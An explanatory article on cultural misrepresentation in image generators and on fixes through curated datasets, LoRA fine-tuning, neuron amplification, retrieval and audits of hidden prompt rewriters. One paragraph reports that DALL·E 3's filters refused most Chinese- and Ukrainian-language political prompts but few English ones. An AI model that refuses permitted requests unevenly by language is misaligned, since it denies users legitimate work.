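# Curating datasets and fine-tuning image models to depict local cultures more accurately

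## What goes wrong when image models depict local cultures?

A text-to-image model produces a picture from a written description, called a prompt. People use these models for work such as advertising, illustration and teaching material, but the pictures often get local dress, food, buildings and ceremonies wrong. One approach is to collect better images of a culture and train the model further on them. Models fail in several different ways, and how much this training helps depends on the type of failure.

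The Chundan Vallam is a long snake boat that crews race at water festivals in the south Indian state of Kerala. In *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026) asked eight current and former residents of Kerala what a picture of the boat must show, and turned the answers into a checklist. Participants mentioned the narrow, pointed stern and the standing oarsmen who steer. The researchers then generated 50 images with five models, including OpenAI's DALL·E 3 and GPT Image-1 and versions of the open models Stable Diffusion and FLUX, but none of the images met the checklist.

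The test is strict, since an image fails if it misses a single item. Even so, 40% of the images of a guide cane (the white stick that blind people use) passed, compared with 10% of the images of the mridangam, a drum of South Indian classical music. Every image from DALL·E 3, FLUX and Stable Diffusion left out the black circular membrane on the drumhead, which the drum needs for its tone. GPT Image-1 instead failed mostly by covering the drum's body with patterns that don't belong there.

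### How a model learns from captions

Image models are first trained on images from the web paired with their captions. LAION-5B, a well-known public collection, holds more than five billion of these pairs. *Exposing Blindspots* (2025), an audit of cultural bias in open image models, describes it as dominated by English and very uneven in its coverage of the world.

Most current models learn from such pairs by diffusion. The training software takes an image and mixes random noise into it:

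noisy image = √a × image + √(1 − a) × noise

Here a is a number between 1 (the clean image) and 0 (nothing but noise), and the software picks a new value each time. A neural network receives the noisy image, the noise level and the caption, which a separate text encoder has turned into numbers. Its task is to predict the noise. The software measures the squared difference between the predicted noise and the real noise, then adjusts the network's weights slightly so that the difference shrinks. Captions earn their place here because they narrow the guess. A long dark smear in the noise could be a boat or a log, and the word "boat" settles it. (Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX predict the direction from noise to image instead of the noise itself. Nothing below turns on the difference.)

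To make a new picture, the software starts from pure noise. At each step, the network predicts the noise in the picture given the prompt, and the software removes a little of it. This typically takes a few dozen steps. Many models also strengthen the prompt's influence by making two predictions at each step, c with the prompt and u without it, and combining them as u + s(c − u). When s is above 1, this exaggerates the difference the prompt makes. The images then match the prompt more closely but vary less from one to the next, which may be part of the reason when every picture of a country looks the same.

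Image models draw rarely captioned things badly because training adjusts their weights to reduce the average error over all image-caption pairs. Suppose that 5,000 captions in a collection of five billion name the snake boat, or Chundan Vallam. That is one pair in a million, and the network can remove most of its error even on those pairs by drawing an ordinary boat. The remaining error, in details such as the stern and the oarsmen, barely affects the average. Captions that don't name what the photograph shows make the problem worse. A photograph of a snake boat captioned "race day" may teach the network something about boats, but it teaches nothing about the words "Chundan Vallam".

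*Toward Cultural Alignment* (Ochieng, Ali and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work on the CuRe benchmark that traced failures to this scarcity: models invent details for the Ethiopian jebena, a coffee pot, but draw better-represented artefacts reliably. A model may still have some knowledge of the jebena that an ordinary prompt fails to bring out, so scarcity alone doesn't establish that it has none.

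### Four kinds of failure

The simplest failure is a picture that shows the wrong thing. Kiden, Peter and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Communities*, ran workshops in which 34 people from many countries generated images with Google's Gemini and discussed them. One example they discussed was canjeero, a Somali flatbread that a model may confuse with chapati or Ethiopian injera. *Culture in Action* (Malakouti, Gong and Kovashka, 2025) gives the example of "elephant, ant, man", an Indonesian hand game similar to rock-paper-scissors. A model took the name literally and filled the scene with elephants.

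For some cultures, no prompt produces a recognisable image at all. A workshop participant from Myanmar asked for pictures of Rohingya culture and described them in detail, but the images showed the faces and objects of other people. "I tried almost every AI platform to generate it," the participant told Kiden and colleagues.

Stereotyping is harder to identify from a single picture. Snow can be accurate in a picture of Finland, but it becomes a stereotype when it keeps appearing in pictures of Finnish advertising, politics and family life. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues, 2026) found roughly this pattern in prompts rewritten by commercial systems. In a step most users never see, these systems pass the prompt to a language model, which rewrites it before the image model gets it. Across 280 everyday subjects, the rewriters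 in DALL·E 3, Imagen 4 and GPT-Image-1.5 repeatedly added "snow", "pine" and "birch" for Finland, and "sombrero", "mariachi" and "cactus" for Mexico. For the Swiss and Nordic settings, at least one of the ten most distinctive words appeared in 77 to 96% of the rewritten prompts.

The fourth failure is that models default to Western images when the prompt names no place. Participants in workshops run by Kiden and colleagues asked for a "standard breakfast" and almost always got bacon and eggs. Some accepted that a model has to draw something when the request is vague, but saw no reason why the result should always be Western. *Exposing Blindspots* measured this default by generating images with five open models, both for six countries (China, India, Kenya, Korea, Nigeria and the United States) and with no country in the prompt, then comparing how the images clustered. The images without a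 country were closest to the American ones, with a similarity of 0.892 out of 1. China and Korea scored 0.888 with each other, so a score this high means that two sets of images are alike, not that they are identical. Because the United States was the only Western country of the six, the comparison cannot separate an American default from a broadly Western one.

Ochieng and colleagues, working with 19 people from five African communities, divided these failures more finely, into eight mechanisms, including substitution, omission and forced insertion. The four broader categories are useful because each requires different evidence. One image can be enough to show a factual error, but showing absence requires repeated attempts, showing stereotyping requires a set of images, and showing a default requires prompts that don't specify a culture.

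### Repairing one fault and leaving another

Fixing one of these faults also does not necessarily fix the others. In *SAVIER*, Thai, Khong and Le (2026) wrote 50 prompts, each naming one Vietnamese thing, such as a Cham tower or a water-puppet show, and listed the visual cues that identify it. They used a model instead of people to check the images for these cues. With plain prompts, images from FLUX.1-dev showed 44.8% of the required cues and images from Stable Diffusion XL showed 52.9%.

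Next they tried an existing remedy, which looks up a description of the object and adds it to the prompt. FLUX's score for cues rose to 59.1%, so the objects had more of the correct parts. But its images as a whole became more relevant to China, rising from 2.54 to 3.08 out of 5, while their relevance to Vietnam stayed at 2.50. With Stable Diffusion XL, relevance to Vietnam improved from 2.66 to 3.00, but the score for cues barely changed. The test used only 50 prompts with one image each, so the exact sizes of these changes aren't very reliable. Still, a researcher who had measured only cues or only relevance would have misjudged the remedy.

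Better models can likewise depict a culture more accurately while exaggerating its stereotypes more. Malakouti and colleagues compared six models on social activities in 16 countries, such as weddings, greetings and games. For countries of the Global South, images from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image included 35% of the expected elements, compared with 26% for Stable Diffusion 3.5. Gemini also scored higher for exaggeration, 0.12 against 0.08, on a measure of how far stereotyped elements exceed their level in real photographs. Across the whole study, however, more accurate images tended to be less exaggerated.

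Stereotypes can also come from hidden prompt rewriting, in which a system changes the user's prompt before passing it to the image model. Urman and colleagues gave original and rewritten prompts for four English-speaking settings to two open models that had no rewriter of their own. Kangaroos and the outback became distinctive of the Australian images only with the rewritten prompts. India was a partial exception, since the models drew bindis and dhotis from the original prompts too. Retraining an image model would not stop a rewriter from adding stereotypes to its prompts.

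### How large the gaps are

*Diffusion Models Through a Global Lens* (Bayramli, Suleymanzade et al., 2025) describes CultDiff, one of the broader human studies of the problem. It covers ten countries: Azerbaijan, China, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Mexico, Pakistan, South Korea, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States. The researchers listed 50 landmarks, 50 garments and 50 dishes for each country and generated images of them with Stable Diffusion XL, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium and FLUX.1-dev. Thirty raters, three from each country, saw every generated image beside three real photographs of the same thing. They rated how similar it was to the photographs, how well it matched the description and how realistic it looked, on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 5 (completely).

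FLUX's images for the United States and the United Kingdom scored highest for matching the description in all three categories. The lowest scores were 2.28 for Azerbaijani architecture, 1.55 for South Korean food and 1.54 for Ethiopian clothing. The last two are about halfway between "not at all" and "slightly".

Bayramli and colleagues suggest that the models favour countries with a large presence on the internet. The results for the United States and Ethiopia fit this, but others do not. With Stable Diffusion XL, China, which they class as well represented, came last for similarity in both clothing and food, while Pakistan, which they class as under-represented, came first for clothing. South Korea did well on buildings but badly on food.

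Some of this unevenness may come from the raters. Each country had its own three raters, so strict raters could lower a country's score just as bad images could. The researchers also recruited raters through colleges for five countries and through an online platform for the other five. Agreement within countries was low. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more than expected by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly, ranged from 0.07 in the United States to 0.17 in South Korea. Kappa can understate agreement on a five-point scale because it counts ratings of 3 and 4 as full disagreement. CultDiff is still good evidence that the gaps exist, though its evidence for the exact order of the countries is weak.

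Its models are also old. In *Qwen-Image-Bench* (2026), professional annotators rated 18 image models for general quality, and OpenAI's GPT Image 2 averaged 9.10 out of 10, compared with 5.25 for GPT Image 1. Progress looks slower in cultural fidelity (how correctly an image shows a culture's objects, dress, places and practices), which those ratings don't measure. *ToolArtist* (2026) reports scores on 732 prompts covering 244 countries and regions, each with a checklist of local details such as the right clothing, tools, livestock and vegetation. Google's Nano Banana Pro scored slightly below the earlier Nano Banana in six of the eight columns of results.

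Current systems still fall back on defaults, including in less visible matters such as social values. *Whose Values Are Generated?* (Lyu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested six commercial and open systems on 960 scenarios that don't specify social values, such as a teacher and students communicating in a classroom. All six leaned towards equality over hierarchy and individual autonomy over duty to the group. Naming China instead of the United States in the prompt mostly changed the strength of these leanings and seldom their direction. Models judged the images, though human reviewers agreed with 84.2% of their decisions on a sample of 60 images.

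### Fine-tuning and LoRA

Fine-tuning uses a smaller set of chosen images and captions to continue training the base model, which is the general model with its existing weights. The network still predicts noise, and the software still corrects the weights. But a garment that appeared in one image-caption pair in a million may now appear in one in fifty, so errors in its sleeves and collar have a much larger effect on the weights.

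Full fine-tuning may change every weight, and large models have billions. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a cheaper way. The weights of a network sit in matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. LoRA freezes an original matrix W and trains two thin matrices beside it, B and A, whose product it adds:

W' = W + BA

Suppose W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, or 1,000,000 numbers in total. At rank 8, B has 1,000 rows and 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 1,000 columns. Each holds 8,000 numbers, so training adjusts 16,000 numbers instead of 1,000,000, or 1.6%. The product BA is still 1,000 by 1,000 and can change every entry of W, but only in a restricted way, because each row of BA is a mixture of the same eight rows of A. The method assumes that teaching a model some new garments doesn't need a more complicated change. B usually starts as all zeros, so training begins with exactly the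 base model. After training, users can share the small matrices as a separate file, and can remove them to get the base model back.

Training of this kind should act most directly on factual errors and absences, since the new image-caption pairs link a name to its correct form. Its effect on stereotypes, and on what the model draws when a prompt names no country, depends much more on curation, meaning how the images are chosen, filtered and captioned. A dataset of festival dress will teach the model to draw festival dress, and may well make a stereotype worse. If every caption names the country, the model gets little direct training in what to draw when a prompt names none. The training also affects images of other cultures, because the added matrices, while active, help generate every image, whether it shows a boat race in Kerala or a kitchen in Norway.

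## Do the models lack cultural knowledge or fail to use it?

When a model draws the wrong flatbread, its weights may contain no information about the right one, in which case someone has to supply pictures of it. Or the weights may contain enough information to draw it, but the prompt doesn't bring that information out. Then a better prompt or a small adjustment inside the model might be enough, and much of the work of building a dataset would be unnecessary.

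Researchers can test this by gradually giving the model more help until the image is accurate, since they can't just read the answer from the weights. If naming the country is enough, the model already had the knowledge. If the prompt has to describe the object part by part, the model could draw the parts but had not linked them to the object's name. If only a photograph works, the model probably never learned the object's shape.

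### Naming the culture in the prompt

Shi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Where Culture Fades*, argue that image models have most of the relevant cultural knowledge. They studied AltDiffusion and PEA-Diffusion, which accept prompts in many languages. Such models often draw a culturally generic building when prompted in Portuguese or Turkish for a traditional one.

To measure this, the researchers built CultureBench, a dataset of 7,932 images from 15 language regions. They found the images through location-restricted web searches and checked them by hand. Each image has two captions, one that names only the object, such as "a building", and one that adds a cultural modifier, such as "an Italian building". The researchers translated the captions into the local languages and used 70% of the images for training, 20% for testing and 10% for examining the models' internal workings.

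They generated images from both kinds of caption. Two model judges, Qwen3-VL and Gemini 2.5 Flash, assigned each image to one of the 15 regions or labelled it unrecognisable. Random guessing among these 16 labels would be right about 6% of the time. The modifier raised the share of correct answers from 21.65% to 35.62% for PEA-Diffusion and from 23.05% to 44.39% for AltDiffusion.

If adding the word "Italian" to a prompt makes more buildings recognisably Italian, the model must have already learned something about what Italian buildings look like, because the word itself contains no information about arches or roof tiles.

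### Finding and masking the cultural neurons

Shi and colleagues next looked for the place where the modifier takes effect. A text encoder processes a prompt in a series of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention updates the numbers for one word by mixing in numbers from the others, and an attention weight sets how much each word contributes. The researchers averaged the weights that connect the modifier to the noun:

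CA(l) = average attention between modifier and noun in layer l

ΔCA(l) = CA(l) with the modifier − CA(l) without it

They averaged ΔCA over many pairs of prompts and looked for a layer that stood out from its neighbours. The average peaked at layer 16 in PEA-Diffusion and layer 14 in AltDiffusion.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. It's unclear what the second term measures, because a prompt without a modifier has no modifier words. The peak may mark the layer where the encoder attaches any adjective to its noun. Repeating the search with "wooden" or "old" would show whether the layer is specific to culture.

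Within that layer, Shi and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder. This small network learns to represent another model's internal activity as a combination of features. It has many features available (4,096 here) but can use only a few at a time to rebuild the original activity, which encourages each feature to stand for something specific. The researchers call these features neurons, although they belong to the autoencoder, not the image model.

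They scored each neuron by how often and how strongly it responded to prompts with a modifier:

score = share of samples in which the neuron is active × its average strength when active

They discarded neurons that also responded strongly to the plain prompts. Only a few neurons stood out for each culture, and these differed between cultures.

The researchers then ran a masking test, switching off the chosen neurons while the model processed prompts that did contain a modifier. PEA-Diffusion's score fell from 35.62 to 7.65, close to guessing. When they switched off the same number of random neurons, it fell only to 33.04. AltDiffusion's score fell from 44.54 to 12.04 without the chosen neurons and to 42.45 without the random ones.

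The chosen neurons clearly matter, but random neurons are a weak comparison because most neurons in a sparse autoencoder are inactive at any moment, and switching off an inactive neuron changes nothing. Equally active neurons with no link to culture would have made a fairer test. PEA-Diffusion's masked score was also far below the 21.65 it reached with no modifier, so masking removed more than the modifier had added. Masking may have erased cues from the prompt's language, or it may just have damaged the images.

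In another experiment that bears more directly on the question, the researchers kept the same culturally neutral English prompt and random starting noise, and activated the neurons for China, Japan, Italy, Germany and Ukraine in turn. The images took on visibly different styles. Activating neurons in the text encoder couldn't do this if the rest of the model were unable to draw those styles. However, the paper only shows example images and doesn't report how often this works.

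### Two remedies inside the model

Shi and colleagues turned these findings into two remedies, both for prompts that name only the object. The first, which requires no further training of the image model, multiplies the activity of the chosen neurons by seven or eight (the paper gives both settings) and passes the result back to the text encoder. Somebody has to choose the strength by hand. In a test of different settings, PEA-Diffusion's score peaked at 35.92 and fell to 32.61 at the next step up.

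The second remedy adds a small trainable module to the sensitive layer and freezes everything else. If h is the layer's output, the module changes it to

h' = h + g(W₂ σ(W₁ h))

where W₁ and W₂ are small matrices, σ is a simple nonlinear function and g keeps the size of the correction stable. The researchers gave the model captions that named only the object and adjusted the matrices to bring each generated image closer to the matching CultureBench photograph, pixel by pixel. Training took 2,000 steps with one image at a time.

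| Condition | PEA-Diffusion | AltDiffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Object only | 21.65 | 23.05 |
| Object only, neurons amplified | 33.91 | 30.06 |
| Object only, one layer trained | 36.63 | 32.66 |
| Object with cultural modifier | 35.62 | 44.39 |
| 100 new captions, unchanged model | 15 | 15 |
| 100 new captions, neurons amplified | 22 | 20 |
| 100 new captions, one layer trained | 35 | 32 |

The gains depend on which neurons are amplified and where the training is applied. Choosing either at random left both models within three points of where they started. The method didn't lower automatic scores for image quality or match with the prompt. In a separate study with 50 people, whom the paper describes as experts in cultural studies, the method's images scored 77.6 for cultural relevance, compared with 60.4 for the next best model.

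But for PEA-Diffusion, both remedies do about as well as typing the modifier into the prompt, and for AltDiffusion they do clearly worse. The benefit is that the user doesn't have to name the culture. This is still useful because it improves the default output, which users can otherwise change only if they know to ask.

On new captions, amplifying the signal corrected only seven more images in 100 for PEA-Diffusion and five for AltDiffusion, which could be chance. It should have worked better if a weak signal were the only problem. The trained layer corrected 20 and 17 more. It was trained on new cultural images, but the part of the model that draws stayed frozen, so the training mainly changed when the text encoder triggers styles that the model could already produce. Data can therefore help even when the model already has the knowledge, though perhaps much less data is needed.

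### What weak activation leaves unexplained

Even when the prompt named the culture, the judges failed to recognise it in more than half of the images. Those failures can't be due to the kind of weak activation that naming the culture fixes.

Missing knowledge is one possible reason, but the prompts or the judges could also be at fault. CultureBench includes prompts such as "box made of metal" and "silver milk jug", and an accurate image of a Chinese metal box may have nothing visibly Chinese about it. A prompt written in Chinese may not call for a Chinese-looking box anyway. When Shi and colleagues tested the judges on real photographs, the judges chose correctly among four options 91.57% of the time, compared with 94.18% for human experts, but that task is easier than sorting generated images into 16 categories. Testing the judges on real photographs with all 16 labels would have shown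 how high a perfect model could score.

The score is also coarse, because an image can be recognisably Korean even if every object in it is wrong, and a recognition test may reward clichés. Shi and colleagues call their explanation a hypothesis supported by converging evidence, which seems about right. They have good evidence that these models have learned broad regional styles that plain prompts don't bring out, but much less evidence on whether they have learned particular things.

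In *Learning Cultural Vectors for Cross-Cultural Generation*, Malakouti and Ghadiyaram (2026) fine-tuned models on cultural images and subtracted the original weights from the new ones to see what had changed. They locate cultural knowledge mainly in the deeper blocks of the U-Net, the network that predicts the noise in many diffusion models, whereas Shi and colleagues found their sensitive layer in the text encoder. These findings are compatible if the encoder passes on which culture the prompt calls for and the U-Net holds what that culture's buildings and clothes look like. Adjusting the encoder could then bring out a style the U-Net has learned, but it couldn't add the shape of a drum the U-Net never learned.

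### Rare objects

CuRe, a benchmark by Rege, Nie and colleagues (2025), covers 300 named items from 64 countries, with 50 each in food, art, fashion, architecture, celebrations and people. The researchers took the items from Wikimedia's collections and generated images with the open models Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and FLUX.1-dev. For each item and model, three people of the relevant nationality rated the results.

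Raters gave the images an average score of 2.1 to 2.4 for similarity to real photographs, on a scale from 1 to 5 where 2 means "slightly similar". When raters learned an item's name and saw an image made from the name alone, they rated the likelihood that it showed the item at 2.2 to 2.5.

General progress in image models made little difference to how well they depicted the named items. Based on ratings from public head-to-head votes on image quality, people would be expected to prefer Stable Diffusion 3.5 over version 1.5 about 93% of the time. But version 3.5 scored only 0.36 points higher on whether the picture showed the named item.

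CuRe also varies how much detail the prompt gives. Banku is a Ghanaian food that the benchmark classes as a dumpling. In the paper's example, the prompt "banku" produced a picture of a bank, and adding "from Ghana" produced a man. Food appeared only when the prompt also said that banku is a type of dumpling, and a Ghanaian rater described the result as a generic dumpling. So the country name, which helped so much with buildings and clothes in CultureBench, didn't help here. The category did help, but it drew on the model's knowledge of dumplings. More detail also improved DALL·E 3's picture of a Greek amphora, but not its picture of an Ethiopian jebena.

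To check whether rarity in the training data is the cause, Rege and colleagues counted how often each item's name appeared in Stable Diffusion 1.5's training captions, which are public, and compared the counts with the ratings. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists have the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated. The correlation was 0.59 for food and 0.40 for celebrations, but only 0.10 for architecture and 0.04 for art. The researchers suspect that many of the buildings and artworks are so rare that their counts hardly differ.

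The figures for food are consistent with the idea that models have little knowledge of things that rarely appear in their training data. They don't prove it, because they are based on counts of names rather than pictures, and the training data may include many photographs of banku whose captions never name it.

Newer evidence shows the same problem with named things. *Going PLACES*, a 2026 study in which people in the Global South looked for failures in image models, includes a case from Karnataka in India where the prompt "Onam", the name of a festival, produced an image of people mourning a death. In the tests by Johnson and colleagues, FLUX.1-dev produced no acceptable image of any artefact. GPT Image-1 did best, and its errors were often partial. It consistently gave the Kasavu saree, a garment from Kerala, the right colour and material but sometimes missed the pleats and drape, so its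 knowledge of the garment was evidently incomplete rather than absent.

### Adding descriptions and photographs

If naming a cultural item isn't enough, the prompt can explain it. *Culture-TRIP*, by Jeong, Choi and colleagues (2025), automates this for Stable Diffusion 2. It looks up the cultural term on Wikipedia, and searches the wider web if Wikipedia has too little. A language model then adds the findings to the prompt and scores the new version from 0 to 10 on each of five criteria: clarity, background, purpose, visual details and comparison with a familiar object. It revises the prompt using its own feedback until the total score passes 40 or it has done five rounds.

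The researchers tested this on 25 terms from each of eight countries. For each term, participants who knew the culture ranked four images from best to worst. The study had 66 participants. For cultural representation, images from the refined prompts had an average rank of 2.18, compared with 2.73 for images from the original prompts, where 1 is best. In direct comparisons, the refined version won 61% of the time. That's a modest improvement over the 50% expected by chance, and a ranking can't show whether even the top-ranked image was correct.

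Pasting the retrieved text into the prompt unrefined helped much less than refining it first, with an average rank of 2.53, and made the images match their descriptions slightly worse. So the choice of information matters, and irrelevant background can get in the way. The average gain was also about 11% larger for terms in the rarer half of the training captions, while for a common dish such as pho, the model drew much the same picture with or without the added information. One would expect this pattern if the model could draw the parts of many rare objects but hadn't connected them to the objects' names.

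Some shapes are hard to put into words, and here a photograph can do more. SAVIER, the Vietnamese system of Thai and colleagues, starts from an image made with a Culture-TRIP prompt and tries to repair it. One multimodal model takes three roles in turn:

- As Curator, it lists what the user asked for and, separately, which visible cues identify the object according to Wikipedia.
- As Observer, it describes the first image without having seen the prompt, so that it can't report what it expects to find.
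- As Refiner, it compares the description with the lists and proposes up to three changes to the prompt.

The image model, with its weights unchanged, then generates the picture again from the same starting noise. This time it also receives one or two real photographs of the object through an adapter, an add-on that turns a photograph into numbers the network can use alongside the prompt.

Thai and colleagues also ran a version with the photographs but without the three roles. The table shows the percentage of required visual cues, weighted by importance, that a model judge found in the images.

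| What the image model received | Stable Diffusion XL | FLUX.1-dev |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 52.9 | 44.8 |
| Culture-TRIP description | 55.6 | 59.1 |
| Description and photographs | 72.3 | 65.3 |
| Full SAVIER repair | 69.6 | 67.3 |

The photographs account for most or all of SAVIER's improvement over Culture-TRIP. The three roles added only one clear benefit, making FLUX's images somewhat more relevant to Vietnam.

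The two models also benefited differently from the descriptions and photographs. FLUX gained 14.3 points from the description and another 6.2 from the photographs, while Stable Diffusion XL gained 2.7 from the description and 16.7 from the photographs. So for the same 50 Vietnamese things, FLUX often seems to have known what the parts looked like without connecting them to the name, while Stable Diffusion XL needed the photographs. Visual knowledge may not explain the whole difference, though. The text encoders in Stable Diffusion XL normally read only the first 77 tokens (words or pieces of words), so they may have cut off or garbled long descriptions, making the model appear to know less than it did.

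Photographs can also make an image worse. Compared with the Culture-TRIP image, the full repair lost required cues on 8 of the 50 prompts with Stable Diffusion XL and 10 with FLUX. For a red-brick Cham tower, the share of required cues shown rose from 66.7% to 100% in one model but fell to 33.3% in the other. The repair also adds one and a half to two minutes per image, and a person has to check the list of cues for each new object.

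The remedies suit different failures. Amplifying neurons, or training one layer of the text encoder, changes what the model draws when the language of the prompt implies a culture but the words don't name it. A written description helps correct factual errors about a named object if the model can draw the object's parts. Photographs help more when the model can't draw the object's shape, and they may be the only one of these remedies that works for a culture no prompt can bring out, if suitable photographs are available. None of these remedies does much about stereotyping. Looking up water puppetry may help a model draw a show correctly, but it doesn't make the model show the rest of Vietnamese life. A lookup also can't change which culture the model depicts by default, because a prompt for "a standard breakfast" contains no cultural term to search for.

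Retrieval also raises the question of which knowledge is worth training into the weights. *Search Beyond What Can Be Taught*, by Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), examined what people ask for on a commercial image platform. Of the 31,537 distinct people, characters, objects and other things in its collection, 93.1% appeared in only one prompt, so no realistic training set could cover them all. On the study's benchmark, where cultural detail is one of twelve categories of difficulty, the leading open models scored between 21 and 28 out of 100.

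Wang and colleagues found that searching for everything made many images worse, because the open models they tested treated irrelevant details in the search results as instructions. They therefore trained the image model first, to see what it could learn, and then trained a second model to search only for the rest. What needed searching differed between image models and changed as each model improved. By this reasoning, a garment or dish that has a stable form and is often requested is a good candidate for fine-tuning, while a festival costume that changes each year is better looked up.

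### Faults added before the model runs

All of this assumes that the image model receives the user's prompt without any hidden rewriting. Urman and colleagues examined this rewriting in an audit of three commercial systems, using a set of 8,960 prompts called WORLDVIEW. The set starts with 280 everyday subjects in English, with no country named. The researchers then placed each subject in 31 settings and translated it into the local language, such as "a living room in Italy" in Italian. The set covers 15 languages.

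One measure was how much the meaning of a rewritten prompt changed when the original named a country. It changed least for the United States in all three systems, so the scenes the rewriters describe when no country is named are closest to American ones. For other countries, the rewriters sometimes added national symbols. When asked for an opposition politician in Australia, DALL·E 3's rewriter put the Sydney Opera House in the background and a koala in the foreground. A prompt for a person doing sports in Egypt became one for a person running past the pyramids.

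Even when a rewritten prompt contains clichés, the image model might have added them to the image without the rewrite. To separate the two effects, the researchers gave the original prompts and GPT-Image's rewritten versions to two open image models, Stable Diffusion XL Lightning and FLUX.2-dev, keeping all other settings the same. Another model then described each image in words, and the researchers counted which words became more common with the rewritten prompts.

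Descriptions of FLUX's images mentioned a Union Jack about 12% of the time with the original British prompts and about 40% of the time with the rewritten ones. For Stable Diffusion XL, the share rose from about 2% to 18%. Deserts appeared in none of FLUX's Australian images with the original prompts and in 14% with the rewritten ones. Each pair of images had the same subject and came from the same image model, so the rewriting must have caused the difference.

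The direct evidence covers one company's rewriter and mostly English-speaking countries, which are not where the problem is worst. The researchers also ran a smaller test for Switzerland, where translating the prompt and rewriting it each changed the images, and the rewriting introduced things like fondue and lederhosen. For the other settings, the evidence is correlational. Depending on the system, 33 to 46% of the terms that distinguished a country's images already distinguished its rewritten prompts. The remaining terms could come from the image model, and for India some of them clearly do.

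Safety filters can also block a request before the model draws anything. Even after repeated attempts, DALL·E 3 refused 72% of political prompts about China in Chinese and 52% of those about Ukraine in Ukrainian, compared with less than 17% for English-speaking settings. These refusals don't show whether the model has the relevant knowledge, although to a user it may look as if the model can't draw Ukrainian politics.

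Fine-tuning the image model can't fix any of this. Suppose a Finnish team trains a model on thousands of photographs of ordinary offices, buses and kitchens. If a rewriter then adds snow and birch trees to every prompt, a model that follows its prompts well will draw them, perhaps more accurately than before. The rewriter itself has to be fixed, or users have to be able to turn it off. Rewriting isn't harmful in itself. Culture-TRIP also rewrites prompts, as does Fanar, a national AI platform in Qatar, when it generates images. But researchers who fine-tune an open model usually test it without a rewriter, so the improvements they measure may shrink or disappear in a product that uses one.

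## How are large national datasets built and used for training?

A few organisations have tried to supply the images a model needs to learn what things look like across a whole country or region. An early example is Japanese Stable Diffusion, which the Tokyo company rinna released in 2022 after training Stable Diffusion further on about 100 million images with Japanese captions. Rinna first trained a new text encoder for Japanese while keeping the rest of the model frozen. It then trained the encoder and the rest of the model together so that the generated images would change too.

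Two later projects chose their images more deliberately. Sber AI, the research arm of the Russian bank Sber, had people pick the images and write every caption, while the Qatar Computing Research Institute automated almost the entire process.

### From 17 categories to 200,000 images

*CRAFT* (Vasilev, Arkhipkin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Sber AI adapted its model Kandinsky 3.1 to Russian, Soviet and post-Soviet culture. The team began with 17 categories, including literature, holidays, national cuisine and famous people. They then listed about 8,000 specific entities in these categories, such as the birch, the writer Maxim Gorky and the pirozhok (a small filled bun).

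Each entity had its own set of search queries in Russian, which software ran automatically. The samovar (a metal urn that heats water for tea) had 17, including queries for samovars shaped like a pear, a barrel or a rooster. The queries for the VAZ-2101, a Soviet car, included nicknames such as "Kopeyka". Searching for the name alone tends to bring up many similar pictures, so the extra queries probably made the results more varied.

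Training on the raw search results didn't work well. Many entities had only a few images, often bad ones, such as frames from old cartoons or scans of old photographs. People therefore reviewed the images by hand, following written rules and examples. They removed blurred, overexposed and watermarked images, images that distorted the object, and scenes with nothing visibly Russian or post-Soviet in them. They handled entities with no good images separately.

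### Why the machine captions failed

The team first tried to generate the captions with LLaVA-NeXT, a model that takes an image and produces text, and experimented with the settings. A short instruction produced captions with too little detail to be usable, while a request for great detail produced descriptions of things that weren't in the picture. Even with the best settings, the captions often contained factual errors and left out names.

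One photograph shows the artist Uldus Bakhtiozina in a kokoshnik, a traditional Russian headdress, with a knife in one hand and a potato in the other. The model described a "headpiece with intricate patterns" and a small round object that could be a fruit. For Yuri Pimenov's painting *New Moscow*, it produced a long paragraph about brushstrokes and warm colours but didn't give the title, the painter or the city.

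For this kind of training, a name missing from a caption does more harm than a clumsy description. The image model can't learn the word "kokoshnik" from a photograph of one if the caption leaves the word out, just as it can't learn "snake boat" from a photograph captioned "race day". The captioning model had much the same gap as the image model, presumably because both had learned from web data in which these names are rare.

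Vasilev and colleagues used only human captions because people took longer to edit a caption from the model (5.23 minutes on average) than to write a new one (4.52 minutes). At 4.52 minutes each, 200,000 captions take about 15,000 hours, or between eight and nine years of full-time work for one person. That doesn't include the hand filtering or the work of a second group, who reviewed every caption.

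The captions ran from two to ten sentences. Writers had to focus on the main entity, name any characters and works shown, and vary their phrasing. They had to avoid guesses, such as what an object might be used for. The team then translated all the captions into English for training, which introduced some errors, such as "cosmonauts" becoming "astronauts".

### Repeating the dataset 50 times

Before training, the team copied the whole dataset 50 times, turning 200,000 image-caption pairs into 10 million. The stated purpose was to help entities with few good images, but copying everything equally can't do that. If the samovar has 500 pictures and a cartoon character has five, the samovar still has a hundred times as many after the copying. The team would have had to repeat rare entities more often than common ones, and it lists better balancing among its plans.

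Copying does make a difference if the cultural images are mixed with general ones. With 100 million general images, for example, the 200,000 cultural pairs would make up 0.2% of the mixture without copying and about 9% with it, so the model would train on them far more often.

The paper gives no such mixing ratio, but the size of the training run suggests that there was one. Training took 500,000 steps on 416 Nvidia A100 chips, with a batch size of four images in the first stage and one in the second. With that many chips, these batch sizes only make sense per chip, so each step used 1,664 images in the first stage and 416 in the second. The whole run therefore processed between 208 million and 832 million images. If they had all come from the cultural dataset, the model would have seen each picture between 1,000 and 4,000 times. That would risk overfitting, in which a model copies its training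 images or produces less varied ones.

Copying also can't add variety that is missing from the web. For some characters from old films and cartoons, nearly all the online pictures are copies of the same poor-quality frames, and the fine-tuned model still had trouble with entities like these.

### Did the Russian dataset improve the model?

To test the result, Vasilev and colleagues wrote 120 prompts about Russian culture. Twelve people compared images from different models side by side and chose the better one based on visual quality and how well it matched the prompt. Kandinsky 3.1 clearly beat Kandinsky 2.2, Midjourney 5.2, Stable Diffusion XL and YaART, which is from the Russian company Yandex. It was about level with DALL·E 3.

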